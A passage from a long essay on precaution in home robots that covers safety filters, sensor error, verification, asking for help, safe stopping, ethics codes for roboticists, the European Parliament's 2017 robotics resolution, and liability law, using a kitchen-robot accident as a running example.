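With α at 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 1.5 metres away, but at only 0.2 metres per second from 0.7 metres. It has to stop at half a metre. A larger α lets it brake later. With α at 3 per second, the limit at 0.7 metres would be 0.6 metres per second.

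The filter changes the policy's command as little as it can. If u_nom is the command from the policy, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

and sends the result, u, to the motors. When the policy commands 0.6 metres per second towards the woman from 0.7 metres away, the filter reduces that to 0.2. It leaves a command to back away unchanged.

People's movement also counts towards dh/dt. If the woman leans towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.7 metres away, the gap is allowed to shrink at no more than 0.2 metres per second, so the robot has to retreat at at least 0.3. If a hand moves quickly, the robot may need to retreat faster than its motors allow. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their filter has this limit. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) triggers an emergency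 stop if no safe action exists.

In a kitchen, a robot must keep its elbow and forearm, as well as its gripper, clear of many obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues use depth cameras and laser scanners to divide the space around the robot into small cells, and mark each cell as free or occupied. Their software then solves Poisson's equation, from physics, to get a smooth function h that is zero on every surface and positive in the free space between. The filter applies the condition at hundreds of points spread over the arm, and adds more points for whatever the gripper is holding. Processing a grid of 1-centimetre cells over the whole workspace took about 260 milliseconds, which is far too slow for a moving arm. With 3-centimetre cells in most places and 1-centimetre cells around the task, the time fell to 8.5 milliseconds.

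### When the distance is wrong

The filter can only use the distance that the sensors report. If the robot is 0.7 metres from the woman but the sensor reads 1 metre, the filter permits a speed of 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.2. With the same 0.3-metre error throughout, a robot that started 1.5 metres away and always moved at the highest permitted speed would enter the half-metre zone after about a second and a half, still moving at 0.3 metres per second. It would then keep slowing as it approached a distance of 20 centimetres from her. The filter's log would show no violation, because the h it calculated was positive throughout.

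A designer who knows the largest possible error, ε, can subtract it from every reading:

v ≤ α(d_measured − ε − 0.5)

The table shows the highest permitted approach speeds with and without a margin of 0.3 metres, again with α at 1 per second.

| True distance | Correct reading, no margin | Reads 0.3 m too far, no margin | Reads 0.3 m too far, with margin | Correct reading, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
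| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.3 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m/s | Must retreat at 0.1 m/s |

The margin restores the right speed when the sensor is wrong, but it restricts the robot unnecessarily when the sensor is right. The robot then halts 0.8 metres from her, and if its gripper can't enter that space either, it can't fetch a plate 0.6 metres from her. Most plates on a table are that close to the person who has just eaten, so a large fixed margin would prevent the robot from fetching most of them.

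Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, tried a margin that grows only when the perception software receives unfamiliar input. They first collected familiar data and found the largest ratio of true error to the software's own uncertainty score. In use, the filter multiplies that ratio by the current score to set the margin. If the ratio were 5 centimetres per point, a clear image with a score of 1 would get a margin of 5 centimetres, and a murky one with a score of 6 would get 30 centimetres.

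The researchers tested the adaptive margin on a simulated model racing car whose perception network had been trained only on small round obstacles. With an ordinary filter, the car never hit obstacles of that kind, but it hit larger squares, triangles and stars in 18 per cent of 1,000 runs. With an adaptive margin it hit none, though it sometimes got stuck. This happened in 66.3 per cent of runs when uncertainty was estimated from how much several networks disagreed, but in only 3.9 per cent with a method that needs a single network. In a separate simulation of a four-legged robot in fog, the ordinary filter failed in 97 of 100 runs and the adaptive filters in none. The robot had no destination in that test, so we can't tell how useful the adaptive filters would have been.

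These results are encouraging, though the less restrictive margin covered the true distance error only about 21 per cent of the time. Something else must have helped to prevent collisions, perhaps the circle that the filter drew around each obstacle, which left spare room at the sides of a star-shaped obstacle. Obstacles in a real kitchen may not leave the same room. Increasing the margin further could make an arm spill the soup it is carrying, because, as *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) warns, very strong corrections can make the commands fluctuate drastically in response to tiny changes.

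No margin protects a person whom the software has failed to detect. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) treats failed detections as a separate danger from errors in position, and the kitchen accident was a failure of detection. The software may well have located the heap to the nearest centimetre, but a filter that kept the arm away from people would have done nothing, because the software had not detected a person. To avoid a collision, it can be safer to check whether a space is occupied than to identify what occupies it. A filter that treated every solid thing except the plate as an obstacle would have steered the arm around the whole heap, both towel and forearm.

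### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, always has a given property. It suits a governor much better than a learned policy. For example, a governor with three modes (normal, slow and stopped) and four yes-or-no signals (person nearby, sensor fault, door open and emergency button pressed) has 3 × 2⁴ = 48 combinations. A program can check all of them to confirm that the robot never enters normal mode while the "person nearby" signal is on. A learned policy that takes camera images as input can't be checked exhaustively because there are too many possible images.

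However, the proof covers only the governor's response to the signal, and the signal can be off while the woman is at the table. If the vision software fails to detect her, the governor switches to normal mode, as proved, and the arm swings. Römer and colleagues' guarantee likewise assumes that measurement errors stay within a known bound and that people don't exceed set limits on speed and acceleration. If a startled child moves faster than that, the guarantee no longer applies.

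*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* calls the difference between design assumptions and actual conditions the "reality gap". Formal methods are precise but may need a simplified model. Tests with a physical robot are realistic but can't cover every case, and simulation lies between the two. The white paper recommends combining them and using the strongest methods on the components whose failure would matter most. It also recommends checks while the robot is running. For the kitchen robot, one check could compare two independent distance sensors and slow the arm when they disagree by more than the error assumed in the proof.

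For a precautionary designer, the main value of verification is that it replaces a vague worry about the whole policy with a short list of assumptions, most of which she can measure or monitor. She can't use it to estimate how often the arm will hit someone.

### Filters on learned policies

Recent experiments suggest that a filter can prevent most violations without making the robot much worse at its job. The table compares learned policies with and without a filter. The figures for Römer and colleagues are averages over four combinations of task and policy, with 30 attempts each. Those for Park and colleagues are averages over the four groups of tasks in which an obstacle moved.

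| Experiment | Attempts per condition | Task success: without filter, with filter | Unsafe: without filter, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues: real arm close to a person or a model face | 120 | 79%, 80% | 56%, 0% of time steps |
| Wilkinson and colleagues: simulated arm among fixed obstacles | 1,600 | 49%, 56% | 77%, 9% of attempts |
| Park and colleagues: simulated arm with moving obstacles | 800 | 69%, 69% | 76%, 27% of attempts |

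The last column mixes different kinds of result. In the two simulations, "unsafe" means that the robot touched or moved an object it should have avoided. In the real experiment, it means that the arm broke the limit for its distance from a person, whether or not it touched anyone. In the feeding task, the counted attempts used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration. A run of 120 attempts without a violation excludes violation rates above about 2.5 per cent. This is good evidence that the method works in the laboratory, but far too little for a product in daily use.

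A filter can raise the success rate because collisions also spoil tasks. In *VLPSA*, success rose by about 6 percentage points overall, but it fell from 49.5 to 39 per cent in the group of tasks where the target object varied. Sometimes the policy kept reaching for something the filter blocked it from touching, and neither component could plan a way around. Even in that group, safe successes nearly doubled, from 20.8 to 38.2 per cent, because many of the unfiltered successes had involved a collision.

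Wilkinson and colleagues also tested an older filter that protects only the gripper. It finished 68 per cent of tasks, more than their own filter, but collided three times as often, in 27 per cent of attempts. The two had about the same rate of safe success. The better choice depends on what the robot is likely to hit. Occasionally bumping into a milk carton may be acceptable if the table gets cleared, but bumping into a hand is not.

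Information also goes out of date quickly. Some earlier filters located obstacles only once, at the start, because the model that identified them was too slow to run continuously. Park and colleagues imitated this by giving a filter one obstacle's exact position at the start and never updating it. When an obstacle then moved for a second and a half, the robot collided in 71 per cent of attempts, almost as often as without any filter (76 per cent). Updating the positions at every step reduced this to 27 per cent. But when obstacles were stationary, the robot collided more often with the updating filter than with the fixed one in seven of eight comparisons, because the updating filter's estimates were less accurate than the exact position. The updating filter also used 49 of the 50 milliseconds available for each step, leaving almost no time for extra checks.

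### When the robot should ask

A filter deals with dangerous movements, but it doesn't help a robot that is unsure what the person wants or whether it can do what she wants. In those cases the robot can slow down, stop or ask. It has to slow down or stop before it asks, because an arm half a metre away and approaching at 1 metre per second reaches her in half a second, while a spoken question takes several seconds to ask and answer.

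*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the simple rule that KnowNo, a system from 2023, uses to decide when a robot should ask for help. The robot draws up a set of actions that might be right. If the set contains only one action, the robot proceeds, and if it contains several, the robot asks for help. It is difficult to decide how plausible an action must be to get into the set, because a model's stated confidence is often too high.

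*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends this approach to robots that may also be unable to do the task. The robot's policy proposes ten movements, and a second model predicts the outcome of each. A third model, which handles pictures and text, describes the outcomes in words and gives each description a probability of matching the request. It also rates "none of the above".

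To set the threshold, the researchers used conformal prediction, a statistical method that corrects for overconfidence. They collected 80 practice cases with known correct answers and scored each one as 1 minus the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option, so a high score means the model did badly. They wanted the robot's set to include every correct option at least 85 per cent of the time, so they sorted the scores in ascending order and took the 69th (81 × 0.85, rounded up). If that score were 0.8, the robot would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.2.

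Suppose the woman says "put the cup away" and the model gives the cupboard a score of 0.55, the dishwasher 0.35, the bin 0.02 and "none of the above" 0.08. The robot keeps the cupboard and the dishwasher as options and asks her which she means. If it kept only "none of the above", it would ask a person to take control and show it what to do.

The researchers tested this on a real arm, with 40 trials for each of two tasks. In the task of placing a cup in one of two bins, people had to intervene for 6 per cent of an average run, compared with 10 per cent when a human supervisor decided when to step in and 16 per cent when disagreement among several copies of the robot's policy triggered a request for help. For inserting a block into a hole, the figures were 5, 6 and 26 per cent respectively. Having the model reason step by step before rating the options often made matters worse, because it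 then classed almost everything as ambiguous, and some versions produced a question nearly every time.

An 85 per cent target is reasonable when only cups are at stake, but much too low when a mistake could break bones. A stricter target requires more practice cases. To exclude even one option at an error rate of ε, the method needs at least 1/ε − 1 cases. With fewer, the threshold lies beyond the last score and the robot asks about everything. The minimum is 6 cases for an error rate of 15 per cent, 999 for one in a thousand and 99,999 for one in 100,000, and someone has to label each by hand. The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble the practice cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that this is less plausible when a robot takes several steps, since each step changes what comes next. Yuan and colleagues reduce that problem by scoring whole sequences, but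 the woman's kitchen may not keep resembling the laboratory's.

A robot can also ask too often. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, note that frequent requests burden the operator, while late ones can lead to failures the robot can't recover from. They trained a robot to ask when past experience suggested that help would be useful. In simulations and a user study, it sent fewer unnecessary alerts and supported novices better without hindering experts. Those users were supervising a robot on a mission, whereas the woman in the kitchen has not agreed to supervise one. If it asks her ten questions during a meal, she may well start saying yes without listening.

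The robot would probably not have asked about the tea towel. A robot asks when it estimates that its uncertainty is high, but vision software can give a wrong label with high confidence. The filter that avoids every occupied space protects better in such cases because it doesn't depend on the robot detecting that it is uncertain.

### When stopping does harm

Most of these methods end by stopping the robot, which is not always safe. If the gripper has pinned the woman's wrist against the table, a robot that freezes keeps it pinned. If the robot freezes while helping her out of a chair, it may leave her half standing. If it freezes while carrying a pan of hot oil, it leaves the oil at the height of her face in the middle of the room. A two-legged robot may not be able to freeze safely at all, because it could fall.

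Designers can choose a different safe state for each task. A robot with a hot pan could put it down on the nearest clear surface, and a robot supporting someone's weight could hold its position until the person is seated again. But the robot needs good vision both to find a clear surface and to recognise that the person is seated. A simple stop is easy to verify because it needs so little information. Each improvement to the fallback makes it harder to verify, because it becomes more like the complex software it was supposed to replace.

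It therefore makes sense to start with tasks that a robot can stop without causing harm. A wheeled robot carrying an empty plate can usually halt wherever it is, causing only a delay and perhaps a blocked doorway. Lifting people and carrying hot oil should come much later, if at all. This ranks tasks by what happens when the robot stops partway through, which engineers can assess before they know how often it will stop.

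### Hazards that nobody defined

A filter protects people only from the dangers someone has written into it. The function h = d − 0.5 does not include temperature, so the filter allows the robot to pour boiling water over the edge of the table as long as it keeps its distance. A designer could add a second function, such as 15 degrees minus the tilt of the cup, and a third for the height from which the robot may drop things, but she has to think of each one. Each new condition also makes it more likely that the robot gets stuck because no movement satisfies them all.

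The filters also contain deliberate gaps. A robot that treated everything as an obstacle could never pick anything up, so Wilkinson and colleagues remove the target object from the map of occupied space, and Park and colleagues exempt whatever the policy seems to be reaching for. If the woman had asked the robot to take away the tea towel instead of the plates, the heap on the table would have been the target, and either filter would have stopped protecting the forearm underneath. Only a limit on gripping force or a soft gripper would have helped.

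Some researchers want users to be able to state new limits in ordinary language. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports on learned filters that take a written constraint and try to enforce it. The filters reduced collisions in two tasks, but the robot still collided in 46 to 72 per cent of attempts when they worked from camera images rather than exact obstacle positions. The rate in *VLPSA* was 9 per cent, but there the danger was purely geometric and the simulator supplied accurate positions. Dangers that depend on what things are, such as bleach in a drinking bottle, are harder still to handle, and tests of semantic safety try to measure how well a robot's model recognises them.

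In the terms of the precautionary principle, a filter handles uncertainty well, because the designer can write "the arm hits someone" into h without knowing whether it would happen once a week or once a century. It offers little protection against ignorance, since nobody can write a condition for a harm they haven't thought of. A slow, light arm may still reduce some of those harms, so a designer who adds a filter shouldn't treat it as a reason to fit a stronger motor.

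## Codes and laws for the people who build robots

Codes for builders are meant to guide decisions that no filter can control, such as how strong a motor to fit and how much to test a robot before selling it. People make these decisions, often months before the robot enters a home. Most codes are voluntary, and few give much help to a designer who doesn't know how likely an injury is.

### Why the rules are for people

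*Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) presents five rules that a British group drafted in September 2010 at a meeting of two research councils. The group included roboticists, lawyers, social scientists and people from industry and the arts. It regarded robots as tools, so it wrote the rules for the people who design, sell and use them.

They argue that a robot can't reliably obey Asimov's first law because it can't know every way in which a person might come to harm. Their main objection, which would hold even if a robot could obey, is that Asimov's laws treat robots as if they were people. Humans design and use robots, so humans must be the subjects of any law. If a robot breaks the law, one or more people are legally and morally responsible.

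In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) distinguish two kinds of morality. Functional morality assumes that a robot has enough agency and understanding to make moral decisions. Operational morality connects what a robot does to the decisions of the people who build, commission and run it. They expect this connection to matter however autonomous robots become. People take more care over a decision when they may have to justify it later, and a robot would have to answer for its own decisions in this way before it could count as a moral agent.

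"Tool" is a slightly odd word for a robot that runs a learned policy, since nobody chose the path that the kitchen robot's arm took. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution on liability and ethics, suggests that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can count as simple tools in someone's hands, and that ordinary liability rules may not be enough.

Murphy and Woods have a good answer to part of this. Designers may be unable to predict a particular disturbance, such as the tea towel, but they can be almost certain that some will occur, so calling an accident unpredictable doesn't excuse them.

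It can still be hard to find out who is responsible. One firm may have built the arm and another trained the policy, and the woman's son may have changed the settings. Boden and colleagues accept that several people can share liability. They suggest a register like the British one for cars, so that an injured person at least knows where to start.

### What three codes require

Under the British rules, designers should not make robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security. Robots should comply with existing law, including privacy law, as far as practicable. Designers should use processes that assure safety and security, and they should not use a robot's apparent feelings to exploit vulnerable people. It should also be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot.

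Boden and colleagues say in their commentary that they want the public to know a company has taken every safeguard before it releases a robot. They also deleted a phrase that would have let owners or manufacturers build self-defence into robots, which they say goes further than existing law. The rule on deception was the hardest to word. It allows a robot toy to seem intelligent, but a buyer must be able to "lift the curtain" and find out what the toy really is.

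Murphy and Woods wrote three laws as alternatives to Asimov's. Under the first, people must not deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people as appropriate for their roles. The third requires it to have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly. The second and third laws are design requirements, even though they are worded as rules for the robot, because only the builder can give the robot these abilities.

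Murphy and Woods have practical reasons for being strict. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University drove a car autonomously across the United States without getting all the necessary permissions, and the authorities stopped it in Kansas. Murphy and Woods describe research groups that would rather ask for forgiveness than permission. They recommend designing for safety from the start, fitting robots with recorders, and using a written safety plan and checklists. They also suggest that developers imagine what a group of experts would write about the robot after an accident.

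*A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession*, which Riek and Howard presented in 2014, covers daily life with a robot in the most detail. It applies to marketers and product managers as well as engineers, partly because most consumer robots in the United States needed little or no ethical review before sale. The code begins with a "prime directive" of respect for human persons, followed by 15 principles. Some concern matters that the other two codes barely discuss, such as racist or sexist robot designs.

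The three codes would affect the kitchen robot in different ways.

| Design question | British rules (2010) | Murphy and Woods's laws (2009) | Riek and Howard's code (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is it safe enough to sell? | After a process that assures safety | When it meets the highest legal and professional standards | When it respects bodily integrity and complies with the law |
| What if its behaviour is unpredictable? | Designers may need to think ahead about learning | Plan for disturbances nobody can specify | Predictability is "desirable" |
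| How can a person take over? | An off-switch is one suggestion | Smooth transfer of control | An obvious kill switch, if consistent with reasonable design objectives |
| How can people investigate an accident? | A register of responsible people | A recorder | Decision paths that investigators can reconstruct |

Murphy and Woods's laws are the most precautionary of the three codes because they require builders to prepare for disturbances they cannot yet identify. But none of the codes sets a numerical threshold for safety. A company with a hundred injury-free visits could claim to have followed a process to assure safety, and the British rules do not specify whether a hundred is enough.

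Riek and Howard weaken five of their 15 principles with a qualification. Privacy, status indicators, kill switches and informed consent apply only as far as is consistent with "reasonable design objectives", and a robot may look human only as far as such objectives require. A company could argue that a large red switch would spoil the appearance of a robot designed to look friendly. Riek and Howard don't say whether looking friendly is a reasonable objective or who decides.

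Smooth handover matters for home robots that remote operators help control, such as NEO and the cleaning robots in San Francisco. An operator who takes over while the arm is moving needs time to understand the scene. Riek and Howard also warn that people lose skill and attention when automatic controls do nearly all the work. They recommend designing controls that need occasional human input and planning some handovers for practice. If the older woman has to do this practice, she may reasonably prefer to clear the table herself.

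### An ethical risk assessment for the kitchen robot

BS 8611, a British standard from 2016, is a guide to the ethical design and application of robots. Boden and colleagues report that it incorporates their five principles. The standard is based on ethical risk assessment, which applies a safety engineer's routine to harms such as deception and loss of privacy. The assessor identifies hazards, judges the risks, chooses measures and checks whether they work.

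The table below applies this approach to the kitchen robot. Severity and likelihood are each scored from 1 to 5, and the company acts when the two scores multiplied together come to 8 or more. The scale, threshold and scores are illustrative and do not come from the standard.

| Ethical hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Score | Measure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras record the woman undressing | 3 | 5 | 15 | Lens cover that closes outside agreed rooms | Try to record with the cover closed |
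| A remote operator watches without her knowledge | 4 | 5 | 20 | Spoken announcement and a light that the operator can't turn off | Ask users who is controlling the robot |
| She grieves when the company withdraws the robot | 3 | 1 to 5 | 3 to 15 | Agreed notice period and visits afterwards | Interview users before and after withdrawal |
| She loses strength because she no longer carries anything | 4 | 1 to 4 | 4 to 16 | Robot leaves light items for her | Measure her grip and walking every few months |

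The first two hazards are likely because they follow from the design. A robot with uncovered cameras in a bedroom will record private moments, and if the company never announces its operators, the person being recorded won't know about them. These hazards warrant prevention without waiting for a study.

For the other two, the assessor doesn't know the likelihood. If she uses the lowest value, she does nothing, and if she uses the highest, she acts on both. The middle value would also be a guess, only a less obvious one. A precautionary assessor would act on the highest plausible score when the measure takes little effort, such as leaving the teaspoons for the woman, and then use the regular checks to narrow the range. A more demanding measure, such as a weekly visit from a physiotherapist, would need better evidence.

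Riek and Howard's concern about therapy robots supports the row on grief. They point out that people can bond strongly with a robot and end up worse off than before when a research project ends and the robot goes away. They want researchers to plan for this. A company that sells home robots could cause the same harm by going bankrupt or shutting down the servers that run the policy.

Severity is also harder to judge than it is for broken bones, because one woman may hardly mind a remote operator in the kitchen while another would find it worse than a bruise. The assessor should therefore ask the people who will live with the robot to help score the hazards. An average score could still hide one person's serious objection, so some measures should remain available to anyone who wants them.

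### The European Parliament's resolution

The best-known attempt to write precaution into a code for roboticists came from the European Parliament. Its researchers prepared for it with an expert study in June 2016. On 16 February 2017 the Parliament formally asked the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, for a law on robots and artificial intelligence (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2017).

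Sources give different results for the vote on the resolution. In the minutes of the sitting, the European Parliament (2017) recorded 396 votes for the whole resolution and 123 against, with 85 abstentions, and EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives the same result. The summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* gives 451 for and 138 against, with 20 abstentions. According to the minutes, those figures belong to a separate vote on keeping the word "strictly" in a passage about who could be held strictly liable, so whoever wrote the summary apparently copied them from the wrong line.

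The Parliament attached a Charter on Robotics to the resolution. It consists of a code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. The code for engineers is voluntary and treats humans, not robots, as the responsible agents. Like Boden and colleagues, the Parliament rejected programming Asimov's laws into robots. It regards the laws as directed at designers, producers and operators, because nobody can convert them into machine code.

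#### The clause on precaution

Under the engineers' code, researchers should follow the precautionary principle by anticipating possible effects on safety and taking precautions "proportional to the level of protection". They should also encourage progress that benefits society and the environment. The quoted wording resembles the European Commission's proportionality condition from 2000, but the Commission left political decision-makers to choose the level of protection. The European Parliament doesn't specify who chooses it for a robot laboratory. A laboratory could set a low level, take modest precautions and claim to have followed the clause.

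The clause also sets no threshold of evidence and applies only to research. The body of the resolution extends precaution a little further by calling for robots to reach the market only after safety evaluations that comply with the principle. It also calls on the Commission to draw up common criteria for choosing where companies may test robots among the public.

Another clause in the engineers' code is closer to a usable limit, since it requires that the risk of harm to people in research should normally be no greater than in ordinary life. Suppose, for illustration, that the woman has a 5 per cent chance of breaking a bone in any year without the robot. If the robot clears her table every day, an injury rate of one in 7,300 uses would add about 5 percentage points to her yearly risk. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot's injury rate is lower than that, researchers would need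 almost 22,000 uses without an injury.

However, the wording also rules out risks "additional to" those of a person's normal lifestyle, and this phrase is ambiguous. Taken literally, it excludes every home robot, since even a very safe robot arm adds some risk to a kitchen. A more sensible reading would compare the person's total risk with and without the robot, including the falls it might prevent by carrying plates.

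The engineers' code also calls for reversibility. A robot should have a model of which actions it can undo and how, so that a user can return to an earlier, good state. This suits precaution because a designer can sort actions this way without knowing how often they go wrong. The kitchen robot can put a plate back on the table, but it can't undo a spill of hot soup or heal an injured forearm. A designer could let it move plates freely and require confirmation before it pours anything. But an accident during a reversible task can be irreversible, as it was in the kitchen.

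#### Licences without a licensing office

The licence for designers contains 13 rules. Designers should include obvious kill switches, make the robot's decisions traceable, analyse uncertainty and possible failures, and make sure that people can recognise a robot as a robot. Under the strictest rule, a research ethics committee should approve the plans before a designer tests a robot in real surroundings or lets people take part in its development.

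That rule puts much of the burden on the designer, who has to persuade an independent group before anyone is at risk. The code for committees calls for a mix of scientific, legal, ethical and lay members, and for continued monitoring after approval. If researchers are conducting a study unethically, the committee should consider withdrawing its approval, and the study should stop. But a company could sell the robot without returning to the committee, since the licence mentions the committee's opinion only for tests and development.

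The licence for users sets out both rights and duties. Users may not turn a robot into a weapon or collect personal information without explicit consent, and they should know that a robot's perception and movement have limits. They also have the right to use a robot "without risk or fear" of injury to body or mind. No maker can guarantee that, and the European Commission rejects zero risk as an aim in its own guidance. Neither document is a licence in the usual sense, because the charter creates no office to issue or revoke licences.

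Parts of both licences match Riek and Howard's code almost word for word, though the resolution doesn't name them. The kill switch clause, for example, has the same reference to "reasonable design objectives". Riek and Howard wanted designers of care robots to consider privacy, perhaps by switching off video during intimate procedures, but the Parliament moved this to the licence for users. For the kitchen robot, that would mean the woman has to remember to switch off the camera before she undresses, instead of the maker fitting a cover that closes automatically.

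#### Liability and electronic persons

The charter was only an annex, and most of the press attention went to civil liability, the rules on who pays for damage. The European Parliament wanted the Commission to choose between two approaches. Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove only that there was damage and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. Under a risk-management approach, liability falls on whoever was best able to reduce the risk and deal with its effects, even if that person was not negligent.

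The resolution also proposes compulsory insurance for some kinds of robot, a fund for uninsured damage, and a register linking each robot to its fund. A person's share of liability should grow with the instructions she gave the robot and with its autonomy, and the longer a robot's training, the more responsibility its trainer should bear. This last rule could penalize a firm for training a learned policy thoroughly, which would be a mistake, since longer training may well make a robot safer.

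More controversially, the Parliament wanted the Commission to study a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. An attempt to delete this option failed by 313 votes to 285. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the charter's insistence on human responsibility, although the resolution accepts that for now a human must be responsible. A robot could pay compensation only from money that people had put aside for it, so the proposal mainly concerns how to organise a fund. A maker could pay a fixed sum into the fund and lose its incentive to build a safer robot arm.

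#### What the Commission did with it

According to EU Reporter, the Commission did not have to follow the resolution but had to give reasons if it refused. It replied on 16 May 2017. The National Law Review reports that it announced initiatives on product liability and safety rules, certification and insurance schemes for autonomous cars, and research funding. None of these was the single law on robots that the Parliament had requested.

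There was a reasonable case for regulating robots through existing law. A speaker in The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* pointed out that the Machinery Directive and the General Product Safety Directive already covered robots. General laws avoid the argument about what counts as a robot, but they may not deal with problems peculiar to machines that learn.

### Duties before and after an accident

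Product safety law applies before a robot is sold, so the maker has to address the danger from a robot arm even if it has never hurt anyone. Regulation 2023/1230, the EU's successor to the Machinery Directive, also places duties on makers before sale. Liability law mostly applies after an injury, but a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them.

The strength of that reason depends on what the injured person has to prove. Under the product liability directive in force in 2017, she had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The European Parliament doubted that these rules would be enough for robots that learn from their own experience and behave unpredictably. With a learned policy, the defect may be hidden among billions of numbers that the woman cannot access.

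Suppose padding costs 20 euros per robot and would prevent an injury for which the company would have to pay 50,000 euros. On cost alone, the company should fit the padding if the chance of that injury over the robot's life is above one in 2,500. If only one injured person in four can prove their case, the company's expected payment per injury falls to 12,500 euros, and the padding saves it money only when the chance is above one in 625. The company then has less reason to prevent the injury, even though the injury is just as bad for the person hurt.

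Liability is an even weaker incentive when nobody knows the chance of an injury. The company can assume it is one in 10,000 and leave the padding out. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer with its own money at stake has to price the uncertainty. If it lowers the premium for robots with good test records or weak motors, the maker has a reason to provide both before anyone gets hurt. But an insurer with no accident data may get the price badly wrong or refuse to insure the robot.

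Some duties in the EU's AI Act are closer to precaution. Makers of systems the law classes as high-risk must assess and manage the risks before sale, without waiting for proof of harm. But in July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. A company that sells the kitchen robot in spring 2027 would not yet have to meet them, even if the robot counts as high-risk.

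China's industry ministry has sought comments on nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots. The mechanical and electrical standards would require makers to act before anyone is injured. Another would cover ethics, and according to 72news.ru the rules would forbid robots to make people emotionally dependent. Such a ban would go further than the European Parliament, which only called for special attention to emotional attachment. It would be a strong response to a harm that researchers can't yet measure well. The standards are still only plans, and a wheeled machine with one arm may not count as a humanoid.

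### Whether voluntary codes make a difference

A company can ignore every code described here without paying a fine. Many of the rules are also so general that it is hard to tell whether anyone has broken them. One of Riek and Howard's principles, "The emotional needs of humans are always to be respected", could justify giving the kitchen robot a warm voice because the woman is lonely, or a flat one so that she doesn't become attached to it.

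The people who write codes also have an interest in the reputation of robotics. Boden and colleagues worry that irresponsible work could make the public stop believing roboticists, as happened to scientists working on genetically modified crops. Murphy and Woods note that one accident can end a whole branch of research. Concern for reputation gives roboticists a motive to follow the rules, but it can also draw their attention to the dangers that frighten the public most. An older woman slowly losing her grip strength probably won't make headlines the way a humanoid kicking a child does.

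Still, voluntary codes can influence more authoritative documents. The British principles entered BS 8611 within six years of the meeting that drafted them, and Riek and Howard's wording reached a parliamentary resolution in three. A customer such as a hospital can then contractually require a supplier to follow a standard. Rules can change when other documents adopt them, as the camera rule did when it moved from designers to users.

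A code can also matter in court. In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the maker failed to take reasonable care. If published codes have recommended recorders since 2009, a company can't easily claim that nobody in the field had thought of them. But a court doesn't have to accept a code as the legal standard, and the woman would still need to show that the missing precaution contributed to her injury. The lack of a recorder didn't break her arm, and may only make the cause of the injury harder to prove.

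Specific rules are much more useful than general ones in a code meant to influence standards and courts. A lawyer can check whether a robot has an off-switch, whether the company wrote a safety plan and whether an ethics committee approved the tests. It is much harder to prove that a designer failed to respect human frailty. Such a code should therefore include more rules that an outsider can check.

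Codes offer less help to an engineer whose employer disagrees with her. Under the Parliament's code, an engineer should promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public, but the code doesn't protect her if she loses her job for doing so. Robert Gruendel claims that Figure AI dismissed him for such a disclosure, which the company disputes.

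## Rules of conduct built into the robot

Codes for robot builders have most of their effect before a robot reaches anyone's home. Once it is there, people will ask it for things its designers never discussed, and it has to respond within seconds. Some researchers therefore build rules of conduct into the robot itself, through program logic, text given to a model, or training.

Suppose she has drunk three glasses of whisky and asks the robot for a fourth. The robot can carry the glass slowly across the room without breaking any speed limit, and a safety filter that only checks distances would allow it. If the whisky harms her, it will be later, perhaps when she gets up to go to bed. A rule about this has to account for what whisky is and what it does to people.

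### What a robot needs in order to obey Asimov

Isaac Asimov set out his three laws of robotics in his 1942 story "Runaround". A robot must not injure people or let them come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. Codes for robot builders tend to address their rules to people instead, and Weng and colleagues doubt that Asimov's laws could keep anyone safe. But the laws are a useful test case because they are short and it is fairly easy to work out what a robot would need in order to obey them.

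The robot first has to recognise people, which the software failed to do in the kitchen accident. In the whisky example, it also has to tell people apart, since the fourth glass may be for a visitor.

The robot then has to predict the effects of its actions. The effect of a fourth glass depends on how large the first three were, what medicine she takes and whether she will walk to the bedroom alone. The robot may have no information about any of this.

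Harm also needs a definition. A broken hip clearly counts, but a hangover may not, and some people would feel harmed if a machine decided what they could drink in their own home. Salge and Polani point out in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that lawyers still argue about what harm is, so programmers have no agreed definition to use.

The robot also has to settle conflicts between its rules. Asimov ranked preventing harm to people above obeying them, so if the glass counts as harmful, the robot must refuse the woman's order. But she may then get up on unsteady legs and fetch the bottle herself, and the first law also forbids the robot to let her come to harm that way. The ranking can't settle this conflict because both dangers fall under the first law.

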